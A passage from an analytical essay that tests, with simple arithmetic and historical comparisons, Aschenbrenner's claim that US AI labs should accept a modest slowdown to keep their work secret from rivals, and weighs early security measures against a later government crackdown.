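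### Is 90% speed with secrets better?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that no laboratory wants to slow down alone and lose to its competitors, but that the country would gain if they all slowed down. He uses a 10% slowdown as an illustration and did not measure it. He writes that it is clearly better for the United States to progress at 90% speed and keep the results to itself than to progress at full speed with "everything instantly stolen".

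We can test this with a little arithmetic. Let the leader work at speed s under secrecy and the rival at speed r once the leaks stop, both as fractions of the leader's old full speed. Over T months, the gap between them changes by

(s − r) × T

The table shows the result after 24 months, in months of progress at the old full speed.

| Rival's speed without leaks (r) | Leader at 90% | Leader at 80% |
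|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +9.6 | +7.2 |
| 0.7 | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| 0.8 | +2.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 1.0 | −2.4 | −4.8 |

The lead in calendar time can grow by more than this. A rival working at half speed would need 19.2 months to make up 9.6 months of progress.

To judge whether secrecy is worthwhile, we also need to know what would happen without it. If the rival works at speed q while the leaks continue, a leader at full speed changes the gap by (1 − q) × T. Secrecy does better only if

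q − r > 1 − s

Secrecy has to slow the rival more than it slows the leader. Aschenbrenner assumes that q is 1 and r is much lower. The first assumption looks about right, since China has stayed about seven months behind. But that also means the United States kept its lead despite poor security, so leaks did not eliminate it.

Nobody has measured r, but the Soviet programme offers a rough comparison. It took four years with the help of spies and might have taken five or six without them, which implies 67% to 80% of its actual speed. If the leader worked at 90% speed, the gap would grow by 2.4 to 5.6 months of progress over two years, which the rival would need about three to eight months to make up.

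The evidence from AI is mixed. One source's account suggests that American defences against copying helped stretch Z.ai's work on GLM-5.5 from five months to six or six and a half. If so, the company was moving at about 80% of its planned speed. But that is only one company's schedule, and copying answers is only one of the leaks that secrecy would have to stop. DeepSeek quickly matched OpenAI's first reasoning models, which suggests a higher r, at least for methods whose existence the leader has announced. A chip shortage would lower r by making the rival more dependent on algorithms.

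If r is about 0.8, Aschenbrenner is right that secrecy would be worth a 10% slowdown, but the gain would be small, and a 20% slowdown would eliminate it. A laboratory that lost a fifth of its output because foreign researchers could not get clearances would lose the whole gain, even if secrecy did no other harm.

### Early security or a crisis crackdown

Aschenbrenner replies that the leader will have to slow down for security anyway. He expects the government to demand a crackdown once superintelligence is close, and he thinks that imposing extreme measures "from a standing start" would slow research far more than adding them gradually. In an invented example, a 10% slowdown for two years loses 2.4 months of progress, while a crackdown that halves the pace for six months loses three. Waiting would lose less if the crackdown lasted only four months, and nothing if it never came. But if AI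 is speeding up research by the time of the crackdown, a month lost then would set the leader back further than a month lost now.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need the top levels to start planning the slow parts now, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. A company could do much of this while its researchers still talked freely, and impose the harshest rules only when it had something worth hiding.
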